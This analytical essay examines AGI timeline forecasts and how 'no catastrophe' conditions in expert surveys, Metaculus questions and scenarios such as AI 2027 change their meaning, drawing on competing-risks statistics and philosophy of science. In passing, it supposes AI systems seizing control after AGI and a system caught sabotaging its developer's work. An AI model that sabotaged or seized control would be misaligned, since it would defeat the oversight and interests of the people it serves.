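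The median respondent in 2016, when asked for a date, expected the milestone in 40 years, so a four-year delay was a small correction. If AGI were now four years away at the normal pace, the same loss of progress would lengthen the wait to almost seven years, a much larger correction relative to the original wait. The condition in the surveys has become more important as the forecast dates have come closer, though its wording hasn't changed.

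### Whether respondents heed the condition

Organisers could test whether the condition changes forecasts by randomly giving half the respondents the question with the condition and the other half the same question without it. None of these organisers did so, although AI Impacts already divided its respondents at random to test other changes of wording. Zhang and colleagues came closest by accident, but they asked different groups of people about different milestones, so the condition's effect cannot be inferred from the resulting dates of 2060 and 2076.

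Comments from respondents are the next best evidence. In 2016 AI Impacts gave some of its respondents an optional box for remarks on how they had interpreted the question, and those remarks would be worth checking. Müller and Bostrom also invited comments, many of which appear in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. Respondents often complained about the milestone. The roboticist Rolf Pfeifer was unsure what "most human professions" meant, and another respondent wondered whether "researcher" was one profession or several hundred. Benjamin Kuipers wrote that "unknown unknowns" mattered most for the timing, but his example was Gödel's theorem, an unexpected result that ended a research programme in mathematics. Stuart Russell expected economic and military pressures to "add momentum" to AI development.

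These comments give the impression that the respondents were thinking about the technology and would have done so even without the condition. They do not show that anyone ignored the condition, since someone who had accepted it would have no reason to write about wars.

The effects of other changes in wording support the same conclusion. In each of its surveys, AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the year when the chance would reach 50%, and the other half for the chance by certain years. The two versions should produce the same curve. In 2023, respondents who named a year put the 50% point 17 years away, while the answers from those who named a chance implied 34 years. Respondents whose answers depend this much on wording probably don't start from a carefully considered curve and then remove the chance of a war. With so much noise, any effect of the condition would also be hard to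 detect unless it was very large.

On this evidence, the condition probably changed few answers. If so, the forecasts for full automation are in practice about as conditional as those for high-level machine intelligence, because respondents ignored wars in both cases. This is a guess about how respondents think, and a split-sample experiment could show that it is wrong.

Calculating a headline date from individual answers adds another condition, which respondents never see. Müller and Bostrom let people tick "never", and 28 of the 170 did so when asked for the year by which the chance would reach 90%. They left those 28 out of the median. Had they treated "never" as later than any date, the median would have fallen at about the 60th percentile of the dates given, probably some years after the reported 2075.

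The gamma curves that AI Impacts and Zhang and colleagues fitted to people's answers have a similar effect, because a gamma curve always rises to 100% eventually. Zhang and colleagues point out that this assumption is "strictly speaking" untrue, since a respondent may think the milestone will never arrive. So even though the question about full automation has no condition on disruptions, the fitted forecast can include a delay caused by a war but not human extinction or a permanent ban. This affects the far end of the curve more than the 50% date.

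### The survival condition on forecasting platforms

The Metaculus question about the first general AI system states no condition, and it is in one respect even broader than the surveys because it concerns the date of a public announcement. If a government built AGI during a war and kept it secret, the Metaculus date would be later than the date the system first worked. A survey respondent thinking about feasibility should use the earlier date.

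But forecasters have a reason to add a condition of their own, because they earn nothing in a world where nobody is left to score them. Call this the survival condition. To see where it comes from, suppose that a forecaster's honest probability for arrival in period *i* is *p<sub>i</sub>*, and that the chance of a catastrophe that ends the platform before AGI arrives is *d*. The honest probabilities for all the periods then add up to 1 − *d*. The forecaster must submit probabilities *q<sub>i</sub>* that add up to 1, and the platform pays the logarithm of the probability given to the period in which AGI arrives. This is a standard rule, because in ordinary circumstances it rewards people most for reporting what they believe. Here the expected reward is

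$$\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

with no term for the catastrophe, since there is no payment in that case. The sum is largest when

$$q_i = \frac{p_i}{1-d}$$

This equals the forecaster's probability for each period given that the platform survives. The forecaster has been honest about the technology but has submitted a conditional forecast.

The size of the effect depends on *d*. If every forecaster behaved like this, the honest curve would be the published one multiplied by 1 − *d*, so its median would be the date at which the published curve reaches 50% divided by 1 − *d*. Drawing a straight line between the median and the upper quartile of the Metaculus forecast, November 2030 and October 2036, gives the following corrections:

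| Chance that a catastrophe ends the platform before AGI | Published curve must reach | Honest median | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | December 2030 | about six weeks |
| 5% | 52.6% | mid-2031 | about seven months |
| 10% | 55.6% | early 2032 | about 16 months |
| 20% | 62.5% | late 2033 | about three years |

The true shifts would be a little smaller, because the curve is probably steeper just after the median than later. With a median only four years away, a 10% chance that civilisation, or at least everyone who might run the platform, will be gone before AGI arrives would be a pessimistic estimate. For most forecasters the correction is likely to be weeks or months.

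Metaculus forecasters have reason to account for a war, depression or ten-year treaty that merely delays AGI, because the platform would still exist to settle the question and anyone who had ignored the risk would get a poor score. In principle, then, the platform's forecast covers nearly all the interruptions that the no-catastrophe assumption leaves out. The survival condition excludes only those that would leave no one to settle the question.

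The effects of AGI itself might also bias the forecasts in the other direction, toward later dates. A forecaster who thinks that AGI could kill everyone, or could change the world so much that scores on a website stop mattering, expects no benefit from being right in those cases. Suppose they give a 40% chance to AGI by 2030 and 60% to a later date. They think there is a 70% chance that anyone will still care about the score if AGI comes by 2030, and a 90% chance if it comes later, because people will have had longer to prepare. That gives a 28% chance that AGI comes by 2030 and the score still matters, and a 54% chance that it comes later and the score still matters. The best forecast to submit for 2030 is therefore 28 out of 82, or 34%, which is lower than the 40% they believe. Nobody can tell from the published median which of the two effects is stronger.

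Prediction markets have the same problem, with money in place of points. For example, a trader might believe there is a 36% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2030, a 10% chance that a catastrophe comes first and makes money worthless, and a 54% chance of neither. Dollars are useful to the trader only in the first and last cases, so a contract that pays a dollar if AGI arrives by then is worth 36/90 of a dollar, or 40 cents. If the trader also thinks that in a third of the cases with AGI, money will lose its value soon afterwards, the contract is worth 24/78 of a dollar, or about 31 cents. The trader's probability of AGI is 36% in both examples, so a reader who treats the price as a probability could be wrong by several percentage points in either direction.

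Even without human extinction, rewards can disappear because a platform closes or because forecasters lose interest or die. If a platform has a 3% chance of closing each year, it has about a 74% chance of lasting ten years and a 36% chance of lasting 34. A strategic forecaster would then put too little probability on distant dates compared with near ones. For a question that allows dates up to 2199, these risks probably weaken the incentives more than the risk of human extinction does.

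A question's annulment rules can also make its forecast conditional, even if its title doesn't mention the condition. When a platform annuls a question, nobody gains or loses, so forecasters can ignore any event that would lead to annulment. If the rules called for annulment after an international ban on AGI, for example, the forecast would be conditional on there being no ban.

All of this describes what a purely strategic forecaster would do. Many people forecast out of curiosity and may simply report what they think, and others may never consider extinction. Metaculus forecasters gave a very small share of their probability to dates after 2199, but they could have produced that number either by leaving extinction out on purpose or by never thinking about it. An organiser could weaken the incentive to leave extinction out by paying forecasters soon after they answer, for instance according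 to how well they predict the answers of another careful group. Forecasters would then be rewarded whether or not a catastrophe followed, but for agreeing with other people and not directly for being right.

### The conditions side by side

The last column of the table describes what each wording excludes when read literally, which may differ from what the respondents had in mind.

| Source | Milestone | Condition | Date for a 50% chance | Events excluded |
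|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | Substitutes for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks | "no global catastrophe halts progress" | 2050 | Global catastrophes that stop progress; not treaties or regional wars |
| Kruel's interviews, from 2011 (AI Impacts) | Roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | No global catastrophe, plus "beneficial political and economic development" | 2035 | Catastrophes, depressions and arguably bans |
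| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Carries out most human professions as well as a typical human | Science continues "without major negative disruption" | 2040 | Major wars, pandemics and collapses that damage science; bans unclear |
| Grace and colleagues, surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 | Every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Same as Müller and Bostrom | 2061, 2060, 2047 | Same, plus laws that only restrict use |
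| Grace and colleagues, same surveys | All occupations fully automatable | None on disruptions; "feasibility, not adoption" | 2136, 2164, 2116 | Only laws that restrict use |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019, recontacted respondents | Every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Same as Müller and Bostrom | 2076 | Same as Müller and Bostrom |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019, new respondents | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid human | None reported | 2060 | None known |
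| GovAI, American public | Almost all economically relevant tasks, better than the median human | None reported | 2026 | None known |
| Metaculus, second half of 2026 | First general AI system devised, tested and publicly announced | None stated; survival condition implied | November 2030 | Only events that leave nobody to settle the question or reward forecasters |

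## Three things "assuming no catastrophe" can mean

A forecaster who dates AGI "assuming no catastrophe" could mean one of three things. They may have considered how the next few years might go, discarded the futures that contain a catastrophe, and estimated when AGI arrives in the rest. This gives a conditional probability in the strict sense, *P(T ≤ t | C)*. They may instead have kept every possible future, removed the catastrophe from those that have one, and estimated when AGI would then arrive. This gives a counterfactual forecast. Or they may have described one future without a catastrophe and not said how likely it is.

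People call all three "conditional", and often the distinction doesn't matter. The distinction does matter when AI advances faster or slower in futures with a catastrophe than in futures without one.

Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who stop taking a drug during a trial. *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers often confuse the drug's effect among patients who followed the instructions with the effect if everybody had followed them. Patients who keep taking a drug may be healthier than those who stop, so their results can be a poor guide to how everyone would have done if they had kept taking it. Worlds that avoid a catastrophe might be equally unrepresentative.

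### When fast progress makes a halt more likely

Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. Without interference, AGI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2030 if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. Governments may impose a halt that prevents AGI by 2030. Fast progress alarms them more, so the chance of a halt is 40% if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow.

Of 200 hypothetical worlds, 100 are fast and 100 are slow. Of the fast worlds, 40 have a halt, and 54 of the other 60 reach AGI by 2030. Of the slow worlds, 10 have a halt, and 18 of the other 90 reach AGI by 2030. AGI therefore arrives in 72 of the 200 worlds, an unconditional probability of 36%. The conditional probability is 72 out of the 150 worlds without a halt, or 48%. The counterfactual probability assumes that none of the 50 halts happens. In that case, 90 fast worlds and 20 slow ones reach AGI, which is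 110 out of 200, or 55%.

The conditional figure is lower than the counterfactual one because excluding the halted worlds removes 40 fast worlds and only 10 slow ones. Fast worlds were half of the original 200, but they are only 60 of the remaining 150. The absence of a halt is evidence that progress was slow, so conditioning on it lowers the probability of fast progress. In a counterfactual forecast, the forecaster supposes that no halt happens but keeps the same view of the technology.

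In general, let *a* be the chance that a given type of world reaches AGI by the date if nothing interferes, and *s* the chance that this type of world avoids an interruption. The counterfactual probability is the average of *a* over all types. If interruptions within each type strike at random, the conditional probability is the average of *a* weighted by *s*, and the gap between them is

$$\text{conditional} - \text{counterfactual} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a, s)}{E[s]}$$

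Here *E[s]* is the overall chance of avoiding an interruption. The covariance in the numerator is negative if fast worlds are more likely to be interrupted, positive if slow worlds are, and zero if speed makes no difference. In the example it is −0.0525, and dividing by 0.75 gives the seven-percentage-point gap.

Unlike a halt, an investment collapse would probably be more common in slow worlds than in fast ones, because investors are more likely to pull out when progress disappoints them. The table keeps the same fast and slow worlds and changes only the interruption. Each interruption prevents AGI by 2030.

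| Interruption | Chance in a fast world | Chance in a slow world | Counterfactual | Conditional | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt provoked by fast progress | 40% | 10% | 55% | 48% | 36% |
| War unrelated to AI | 25% | 25% | 55% | 55% | 41% |
| Investment collapse after slow progress | 10% | 40% | 55% | 62% | 47% |

The overall chance of an interruption is 25% in every row, but the conditional probability ranges from 48% to 62%. If a forecaster assumes away halts, wars and collapses together, these effects may partly cancel, but nobody can tell by how much without estimating how each type of interruption depends on AI progress.

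Even for a deliberate halt, it isn't certain whether fast progress raises or lowers the probability. David Chalmers (2010) suggested in *The Singularity* that most people might become disinclined to build human-level AI as it drew closer, which would make halts more common when progress is fast. But when he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent such AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. If they were right, fast progress might cause a race instead of a halt.

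How long the condition has to hold also matters. Suppose AGI is equally likely to take 5 years or 35, and a war unrelated to AI has a 2% chance of starting in any year. The chance of avoiding war until AGI arrives is 90% if it takes 5 years but only 49% if it takes 35. Assuming no war before AGI therefore raises the probability of the shorter wait from 50% to 65%. This happens even though the war has nothing to do with AI, because a longer wait leaves more time for a war to start. A forecaster could avoid this effect by fixing the period in advance, for example by assuming no war before 2030.

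### Catastrophes caused by AI

The same selection happens when a forecaster assumes that AI itself causes no catastrophe. Capable systems are more dangerous than weak ones, so this assumption mostly removes the worlds where AI is advancing fastest.

Suppose the same 200 worlds have no halts, but in 30% of the fast worlds and 5% of the slow ones, people use AI to engineer a devastating pandemic before AGI exists, which keeps AGI from arriving by 2030. Among the worlds that escape the pandemic, AGI arrives by 2030 in 63 of 70 fast worlds and 19 of 95 slow ones, so the conditional probability is about 50%. If the pandemics were prevented, the probability across all 200 worlds would be 55%, as before.

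Excluding worlds where a catastrophe comes after AGI can make AGI look less likely than it is. Suppose nothing interferes with AI development and 110 of the 200 worlds reach AGI by 2030, but in 22 of those the AI systems seize control before the end of that year. None of these takeovers delays AGI, so the unconditional and counterfactual probabilities are both 55%. A forecaster who keeps only the worlds without a catastrophe by the end of 2030 is left with 88 that have AGI and 90 that don't, and gets 49%. This figure is lower because all 22 discarded worlds had reached AGI.

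Forecasters can easily avoid this by assuming no catastrophe *before the milestone*, but the usual wordings omit that limit. *AI 2027* assumed that "no large-scale catastrophes happen". Read strictly, this also rules out a catastrophe that a superhuman AI causes a week after it is created, which surely wasn't the intended meaning.

### What a scenario leaves out

The absence of a war from *AI 2027* is weak evidence that war is unlikely, partly because of how Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story. They wrote one period at a time, each following from the one before, until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. A story written this way can leave out events that are quite likely overall. If a war has a 5% chance of starting in any quarter, a writer who asks each time what will most probably happen next will never include one, even though the chance of at least one war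 over 16 quarters is 56%.

The date in a scenario is neither a conditional median nor a counterfactual one. It may be close to both if the writers chose events near the middle of their expectations, but they have to say separately that they did. Adding detail makes a scenario less likely to come true as a whole, but it doesn't make the date less accurate. If a scenario has 20 details, each 80% likely given the ones before, the chance that all of them are right is about 1%.

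People can still compare a scenario with events. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues judged that AI had been advancing at roughly 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. The scenario got some details wrong, such as the Chinese government combining the country's AI projects into one. They calculated that at 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. This calculation turns the scenario into a forecast, but only by assuming that progress continues at the same pace and, once more, that nothing interrupts it.

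### "Absent defeaters"

Chalmers made the best-known philosophical claim with a condition of this kind. He argued that there will be human-level AI within centuries, AI more intelligent than any human within decades after that, and superintelligence within further decades. Each step carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops humans or machines from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as disasters, disinclination or active prevention. He thought the most likely defeaters involved people or AIs not wanting to continue.

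This is closer to a counterfactual claim than to a conditional probability. Chalmers was arguing about what people have the capacity to build, so a law that stopped them from building AGI would not show that he was wrong. He also gave a probability of "somewhere over one-half" for human-level AI before 2100, without repeating the condition, so that number may be unconditional.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in New York and wrote a scathing account, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies published. According to Pigliucci, when someone asked what a defeater was, Chalmers said it was more or less any obstacle that people or nature could put in the way of AI development. Pigliucci objected that without a proper classification of defeaters, the argument amounts to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)."

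A serious objection to any forecast with a loose condition is that the condition can make the forecast true by definition. If a defeater is any event that prevents AGI by a given date, then AGI is certain to arrive by that date absent defeaters, whichever date the forecaster picks. On those terms, even a forecast of AGI by next week could not be wrong, so it would provide no information about AI.

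Chalmers saw this problem and explicitly avoided defining a defeater as anything that would prevent superintelligence, because that would make his conclusion "near-trivial". He also describes obstacles that are not defeaters. Humans may already be near the upper limit of possible intelligence, or they may be unable to build anything smarter than themselves. Improvements could also shrink, so that a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. His prediction is therefore not empty, because any of these obstacles could make it fail even in a peaceful world that was trying hard to build superintelligence.

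Chalmers's treatment of limited resources is weaker. If developers run out of energy or money, one could say either that something prevented them from using their capacity or that they never had it. He acknowledged in a footnote that this distinction is blurry, but thought it did not matter much for his purposes. In his reply to commentators, also called *The Singularity*, he counts resource limitations among the defeaters. That was reasonable for an argument about what will happen over centuries. But a forecast for 2030 that assumed no resource limitations would be almost useless, because a shortage of chips or electricity is one of the main reasons AGI could arrive later than forecast.

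In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes a similar claim, the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He reasons that even a neglected technology becomes easy to develop once general knowledge and instruments have improved enough, so research funding choices affect when people get a capability but not whether they do.

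Bostrom shows that the conjecture is not a tautology by giving two ways it could be false. A capability could be physically possible but too difficult to reach, even with indefinitely long effort. Or people could be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though science continues.

A permanent ban on AGI would be an example of the latter, if no other technology could provide the same capability. Bostrom and Chalmers both predict roughly that advanced AI will come unless something stops it, but such a ban would refute only Bostrom's conjecture, because science as a whole would carry on. Chalmers's condition counts the ban as a defeater, so his claim would survive. Bostrom's condition resembles the one he later wrote with Müller for their expert survey, which suggests that he would not have counted a ban on AI alone as a disruption to science.

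### Other things equal

Philosophers of science have long debated "ceteris paribus" laws, which hold only if other things are equal. A standard example is that people buy less of something when its price rises. Earman and Roberts describe Marc Lange's dilemma that such a law is either false or trivial. Without the clause, the law is false, since people sometimes buy more of something when its price rises. If the clause means "unless they don't", the law is trivially true. Earman and Roberts thought philosophers had made little real progress on the problem and should dissolve it instead of solving it.

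Lange's later paper *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* argues that such a clause is not "poisonously indeterminate in meaning". If so, forecasters don't need to list everything that could go wrong, as long as people understand the condition well enough to agree afterwards on whether it held. Most people would agree that a nuclear war breaks a no-catastrophe assumption. They would be much less likely to agree about a six-month pause at one company, so the forecaster has to state how the condition applies to it.

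The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* distinguishes clauses that require certain factors to be absent from those that require other factors to stay the same. It also distinguishes clauses that list the factors from those that leave them open. The no-catastrophe assumption requires catastrophes to be absent, whereas Kruel's condition, which AI Impacts summarised as "business as usual", requires things to stay much as they are. The *AI 2027* forecasters listed a solar flare, a pandemic and a nuclear war, but introduced them with "e.g.", which left the list partly open.

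A conditional forecast is testable if people can check whether its condition held without first looking at whether AGI arrived. They can do this for "no war between the United States and China before 2030, and no law limiting the size of training runs". If neither happens and AGI doesn't arrive by 2030, someone who gave it a 90% chance under that condition has forecast badly and can't blame the miss on a war or a law. "No serious obstacles" is not a checkable condition in this sense, because people would probably decide which obstacles were serious by looking at whether AGI arrived.

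Even when a condition is precise, each exclusion leaves fewer worlds in which anyone can test the forecast. If a halt is excluded and has a 25% chance of happening, there is a 25% chance that the forecast will never be tested. If the exclusions covered nine worlds in ten, the forecast would still be meaningful but rarely useful.

### Why data cannot reveal the counterfactual

Forecasters can test a conditional probability if they can check whether its condition was met. But once a halt has happened, they can't test a counterfactual forecast this way, because nobody can observe when AGI would have arrived without the halt.

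Statisticians call this the problem of competing risks. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) defines a competing event as one that makes the event of interest impossible. For example, someone who dies of heart disease can no longer die of prostate cancer. A permanent ban on AGI fits this definition. A temporary halt doesn't, but if it lasts past a question's deadline, it has the same effect on that question.

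Researchers distinguish between the crude and net probabilities of dying from prostate cancer by a given age. The crude probability is the chance in a world where people also die of other causes, such as heart disease. The net probability is the chance if prostate cancer were the only possible cause of death. In the AGI example, the crude probability is the unconditional 36% and the net probability is the counterfactual 55%.

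Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that crude probabilities do not determine net ones. He imagined that each animal in an experiment has a potential survival time for every cause of death, meaning the age at which it would die if that cause were the only one. Researchers observe only the shortest of these times and its cause. Tsiatis showed that for any crude probabilities they observe, some set of independent survival times would produce the same data. Infinitely many sets of dependent times would too, and these can imply very different net probabilities. So even a perfect fit by a model that assumes independence is no evidence that the causes are independent.

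He illustrated how large the error can be with two invented diseases. The chance that an animal survives both the first disease to age *t*<sub>1</sub> and the second to age *t*<sub>2</sub> is

$$e^{-\lambda t_1 - \mu t_2 - \delta t_1 t_2}$$

where δ measures how strongly the two survival times depend on each other. If only the first disease existed, the chance of surviving to age *t* would be *e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup>. A researcher who had perfect data on deaths from both diseases, but wrongly assumed that they were independent, would instead calculate *e*<sup>−λ*t* − δ*t*²/2</sup>. With λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, two of the values Tsiatis used, the true chance of surviving to age 10 is 37% and the calculated one is 14%.

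The same thing can happen to an observer who can see all 200 worlds but can't tell which are fast. The observer counts 72 with AGI by 2030, 50 with a halt and 78 with neither. If halts occur at random, 48% of the halted worlds would have reached AGI, the same share as in the others, and the counterfactual probability is 48%. If halts mostly occur in fast worlds, as in the example, 38 of the 50 would have reached AGI, and the probability is 55%. Both explanations fit the counts. From the counts alone, the observer can conclude only that the probability is between 36%, if none of the halted worlds would have reached AGI, and 61%, if all of them would have.

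Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, found conditions under which researchers can use measured characteristics of each case, such as a patient's age, to recover the net probabilities in two common families of models. In the AGI example, knowing whether each world was fast or slow would be enough. The 54 fast worlds that reached AGI came from the 60% of fast worlds without a halt, so they stand for 54/0.6 = 90 worlds. Likewise, the 18 slow worlds that reached AGI stand for 18/0.9 = 20. The total is 110 out of 200, the correct 55%.

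Young and colleagues say this kind of correction requires that, among cases with the same measured history, the competing event be unrelated to what would have happened without it. Some cases of every kind must also avoid the competing event. If governments halted AI in every world where it progressed quickly, nobody could observe how AI would develop in such a world without a halt. Finally, the imagined intervention must be well defined. Young and colleagues consider this requirement especially problematic when researchers suppose they have eliminated all other causes of death without saying how.

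AGI forecasters have the same difficulty when they imagine a world without a war over Taiwan. China's leaders might have lost interest in the island, in which case trade would probably be freer and chips cheaper. Or they might have been afraid of the American military, in which case both countries might be spending heavily on military AI. AGI could arrive at different times in these two worlds.

AGI forecasters can observe only one world, and AGI hasn't arrived in it yet. Records of other technologies don't solve this problem, because if a government blocked a line of research, nobody knows when it would have succeeded. So a counterfactual date for AGI has to rest on a theory of how AI progress works and what makes interruptions more likely. Forecasters may have good evidence for parts of that theory, but a track record of predictions alone could not confirm the date.

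Track records could make a good counterfactual forecaster look bad. In the example, a forecaster who correctly gives 55% would be tested only in worlds without a halt, where AGI arrives 48% of the time, and so would seem overconfident about AI progress.

### Which reading the wordings support

The models in use produce counterfactual dates, whatever the modellers call them. A modeller runs each technical possibility, fast or slow, forward to AGI without interruption and gives it the same weight it had at the start. To produce a conditional probability, the modeller would have to give less weight to the fastest runs if those were the most likely to provoke a halt, and the models have no step for this. The *AI 2027* forecasters' wording could have described either kind of forecast, but their models removed interruptions without updating the estimate of how fast the technology was moving.

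In August, Lifland and colleagues adopted the wording "conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible", which is also counterfactual even though it uses the word "conditional". A strictly conditional forecast would cover only the worlds in which nobody held back. Those worlds would be unusual, because either AI systems gave their developers nothing to worry about or the companies were exceptionally reckless. The group gave no sign of wanting a forecast about only those worlds.

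Hernán and colleagues warn against estimating the effects of treatments that no doctor would give, such as keeping patients on a drug despite serious side effects. The August wording has the same problem if it requires a company to keep training a system after catching it sabotaging the company's work.

The November wording, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", can be read as counterfactual or conditional. Lifland and colleagues reached their dates mainly by projecting trends, which gives a counterfactual forecast. But most readers will treat it as conditional, and if 2027 ends without a slowdown and without a superhuman AI researcher, they will say it was wrong. The forecasters called for a pause in the same post. If governments and companies respond to fast progress by pausing, a world with no slowdown through 2027 is more likely to be one where progress was disappointing, so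 the two readings could differ noticeably.

The forecasters could make the wording more precise by borrowing a rule from clinical trials. In an example from Hernán and colleagues, a patient who stops taking a drug because he dislikes his doctor has departed from the treatment plan, but a patient who stops because of serious side effects has followed it, since the plan tells patients to stop in that case. AI forecasters could similarly specify whether a company's pause after a dangerous test result counts as a deliberate slowdown or as part of ordinary AI development.

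The surveys' instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption is most naturally read as a conditional, since respondents are supposing something about the future that may well be true. Respondents who thought only about the technology would still have given a counterfactual date. Kruel's condition of "beneficial political and economic development" can only be read as a conditional, because a world where politics and the economy go badly has no single event to remove, so a forecaster can only exclude that world.

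The survival condition on Metaculus also makes the forecast strictly conditional. If extinction is more likely where AI advances fast, then AI advances more slowly than average in the worlds that remain, so the crowd's date for AGI will be later than a counterfactual one.

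## How to convert one kind of forecast into the other

To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, a reader needs the chance of an interruption and the chance that AGI arrives in time despite one. As before, *T* is the date on which AGI arrives. *C* now means that no interruption occurs before date *t*:

$$P(T \le t) = P(T \le t \mid C)\,P(C) + P(T \le t \mid \text{not } C)\,P(\text{not } C)$$

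In August 2026, Brendan Halstead forecast a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, conditional on no interruption. If, for illustration, the chance of no interruption before then is 80%, the uninterrupted worlds contribute 60% of 80%, or 48 percentage points. If an automated coder also arrives by the deadline in 20% of the interrupted worlds, they add 4 points, and the unconditional probability is 52%.

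This calculation treats Halstead's figure as the probability among worlds without an interruption. His figure is closer to a counterfactual probability, so it would need to be lowered before the calculation if fast progress tends to provoke halts.

### Bounds on the answer

The 20% chance of AGI in interrupted worlds was a guess, and a reader may have no basis for one. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) applies the same rule to samples in which some outcomes are missing. If nothing is known about the missing cases, the probability of the outcome among them could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. In the AGI example, the answer then lies between 48% and 68%. The range is always as wide as the chance of an interruption, here 20 points, and narrowing it requires a further assumption.

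The top of the range assumes that an automated coder arrives on time in every interrupted world. That is unlikely, but the rule has to allow for wars that speed AI up, since a government at war might put far more money into AI than companies would in peacetime. A reader who assumes that an automated coder is no more likely to arrive on time in interrupted worlds than in uninterrupted ones can lower the upper limit to 60%. But that assumption could fail if a halt is short and mostly strikes worlds that were already close to the milestone, since those worlds might still reach it before the others.

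People who quote the 60% as unconditional are in effect assuming that interrupted worlds reach the milestone as often as the rest. Statisticians make the same assumption when they treat data as "missing at random". Manski thinks the assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. His general principle is that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger, which is a reason to report the range of 48–68% alongside any single figure.

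Manski's researchers can count how many outcomes are missing, whereas AGI forecasters have to estimate the chance of an interruption. If the chance of avoiding one could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, the range widens to 42–72%.

The rule also works in reverse:

$$P(T \le t \mid C) = \frac{P(T \le t) - P(T \le t \mid \text{not } C)\,P(\text{not } C)}{P(C)}$$

The Metaculus crowd gave a 50% chance that someone will announce a general AI system by November 2030. With the same illustrative numbers, an 80% chance of no interruption and a 20% chance that the system arrives by then despite an interruption, the probability conditional on no interruption is 57.5%. If the chance of arrival despite an interruption is unknown, the conditional probability could be anywhere from 37.5% to 62.5%.

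### Only interruptions before AGI count

*C* fails if an interruption happens at any time before *t*, even if AGI already exists. But a war that starts after AGI exists can't delay it. So even if every interruption stopped progress for good, some of the worlds with an interruption before *t* would have reached AGI first.

A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose AGI has a constant rate of arrival *g* and permanent interruptions have a constant rate *r*, and that neither affects the other. The chance that the interruption comes first is *r*/(*g* + *r*), and the unconditional chance of AGI by time *t* is

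$$P(T \le t) = \frac{g}{g+r}\left(1 - e^{-(g+r)t}\right)$$

Suppose *r* is 5% a year and AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within three years if nothing interferes. If the arrival rate is constant and the median arrival time is *m* years, the rate is 0.693/*m* a year, so *g* is 0.693/3, or about 23% a year.

Of 1,000 hypothetical worlds that start under these conditions, 201 reach AGI in the first year and 44 suffer an interruption, which leaves 755. In the second year, 152 reach AGI and 33 suffer an interruption, which leaves 570. In the third year, 115 reach AGI and 25 suffer an interruption. After three years, 468 worlds have AGI, so the unconditional probability is about 47%. It reaches 50% at about 3.3 years, four months later than the conditional median. In the long run, an interruption comes first in about 18% of worlds, and those worlds never reach AGI.

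Multiplying the 50% conditional probability by the 86% chance of three years without an interruption gives 43%. This is too low because it leaves out 38 worlds in which AGI arrives and an interruption follows before the three years are up.

Real rates change from year to year, and medical statisticians have a more general version of the formula for that case. Hinchliffe and Lambert (2013), in *Flexible parametric modelling of cause-specific hazards to estimate cumulative incidence functions*, use it to estimate how many cancer patients will die of their cancer when they could also die of something else. In the notation used here, it is

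$$P(T \le t) = \int_0^t g(u)\,\exp\left(-\int_0^u \left[g(v)+r(v)\right]dv\right)du$$

The exponential is the chance that neither AGI nor an interruption has happened by time *u*, and *g*(*u*) is the rate at which AGI arrives in the worlds that remain. A spreadsheet can approximate the formula by repeating the count of 1,000 worlds for each year, using that year's rates.

The error from ignoring competing events can be large. Patients on peritoneal dialysis, a treatment for kidney failure, may die, switch to another form of dialysis or receive a transplant. *Overestimation of the probability of death on peritoneal dialysis* compares two ways of estimating the probability of each outcome within five years. When the standard method estimates the probability of one outcome, it drops patients once they leave for another reason, which assumes that they would have faced the same risks as those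 who stayed. It gives 50% for death, 59% for a switch and 39% for a transplant. These add up to 148%, although a patient's treatment can end in only one of the three ways. A method that allows for competing events gives 30%, 32% and 26%, which leaves 12% still on the treatment.

The standard method's 50% is an estimate of the net probability, which is the medical counterpart of a counterfactual AGI forecast. Hinchliffe and Lambert think such numbers are of little use to patients making real decisions, even when the causes are independent.

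### Why the condition matters less when AGI is close

Suppose the interruption rate is still 5% a year, but the conditional median is 20 years away instead of three. The probability that an interruption comes first is now about 59%. AGI ever arrives in only 41% of worlds, so the unconditional forecast has no median. In this model, that happens whenever the conditional median is more than about 14 years away, because an interruption is then more likely than not to come first.

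So leaving out the condition misleads readers by a few months if the forecaster's median is three years away, but hides the most likely outcome if it is 20 years away. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made their estimates in 2023 for a deadline about 20 years away, and they advise readers who expect transformative AGI within five or ten years to use substantially lower chances of derailment. For example, their 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, if spread evenly, would be about 2.5% a year, or about 7% over three years.

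But shorter timelines reduce the risk of a catastrophe before AGI only if that risk builds up over time. Suppose governments have a 20% chance of halting AI whenever it first reaches some alarming capability. That chance is the same whether AI reaches the capability in three years or in 20. Shorter timelines could still reduce it if AI went from that capability to AGI before governments could agree on a halt. So shorter timelines reduce the effect of the no-catastrophe condition most for events such as natural pandemics, and perhaps hardly at all for deliberate slowdowns.

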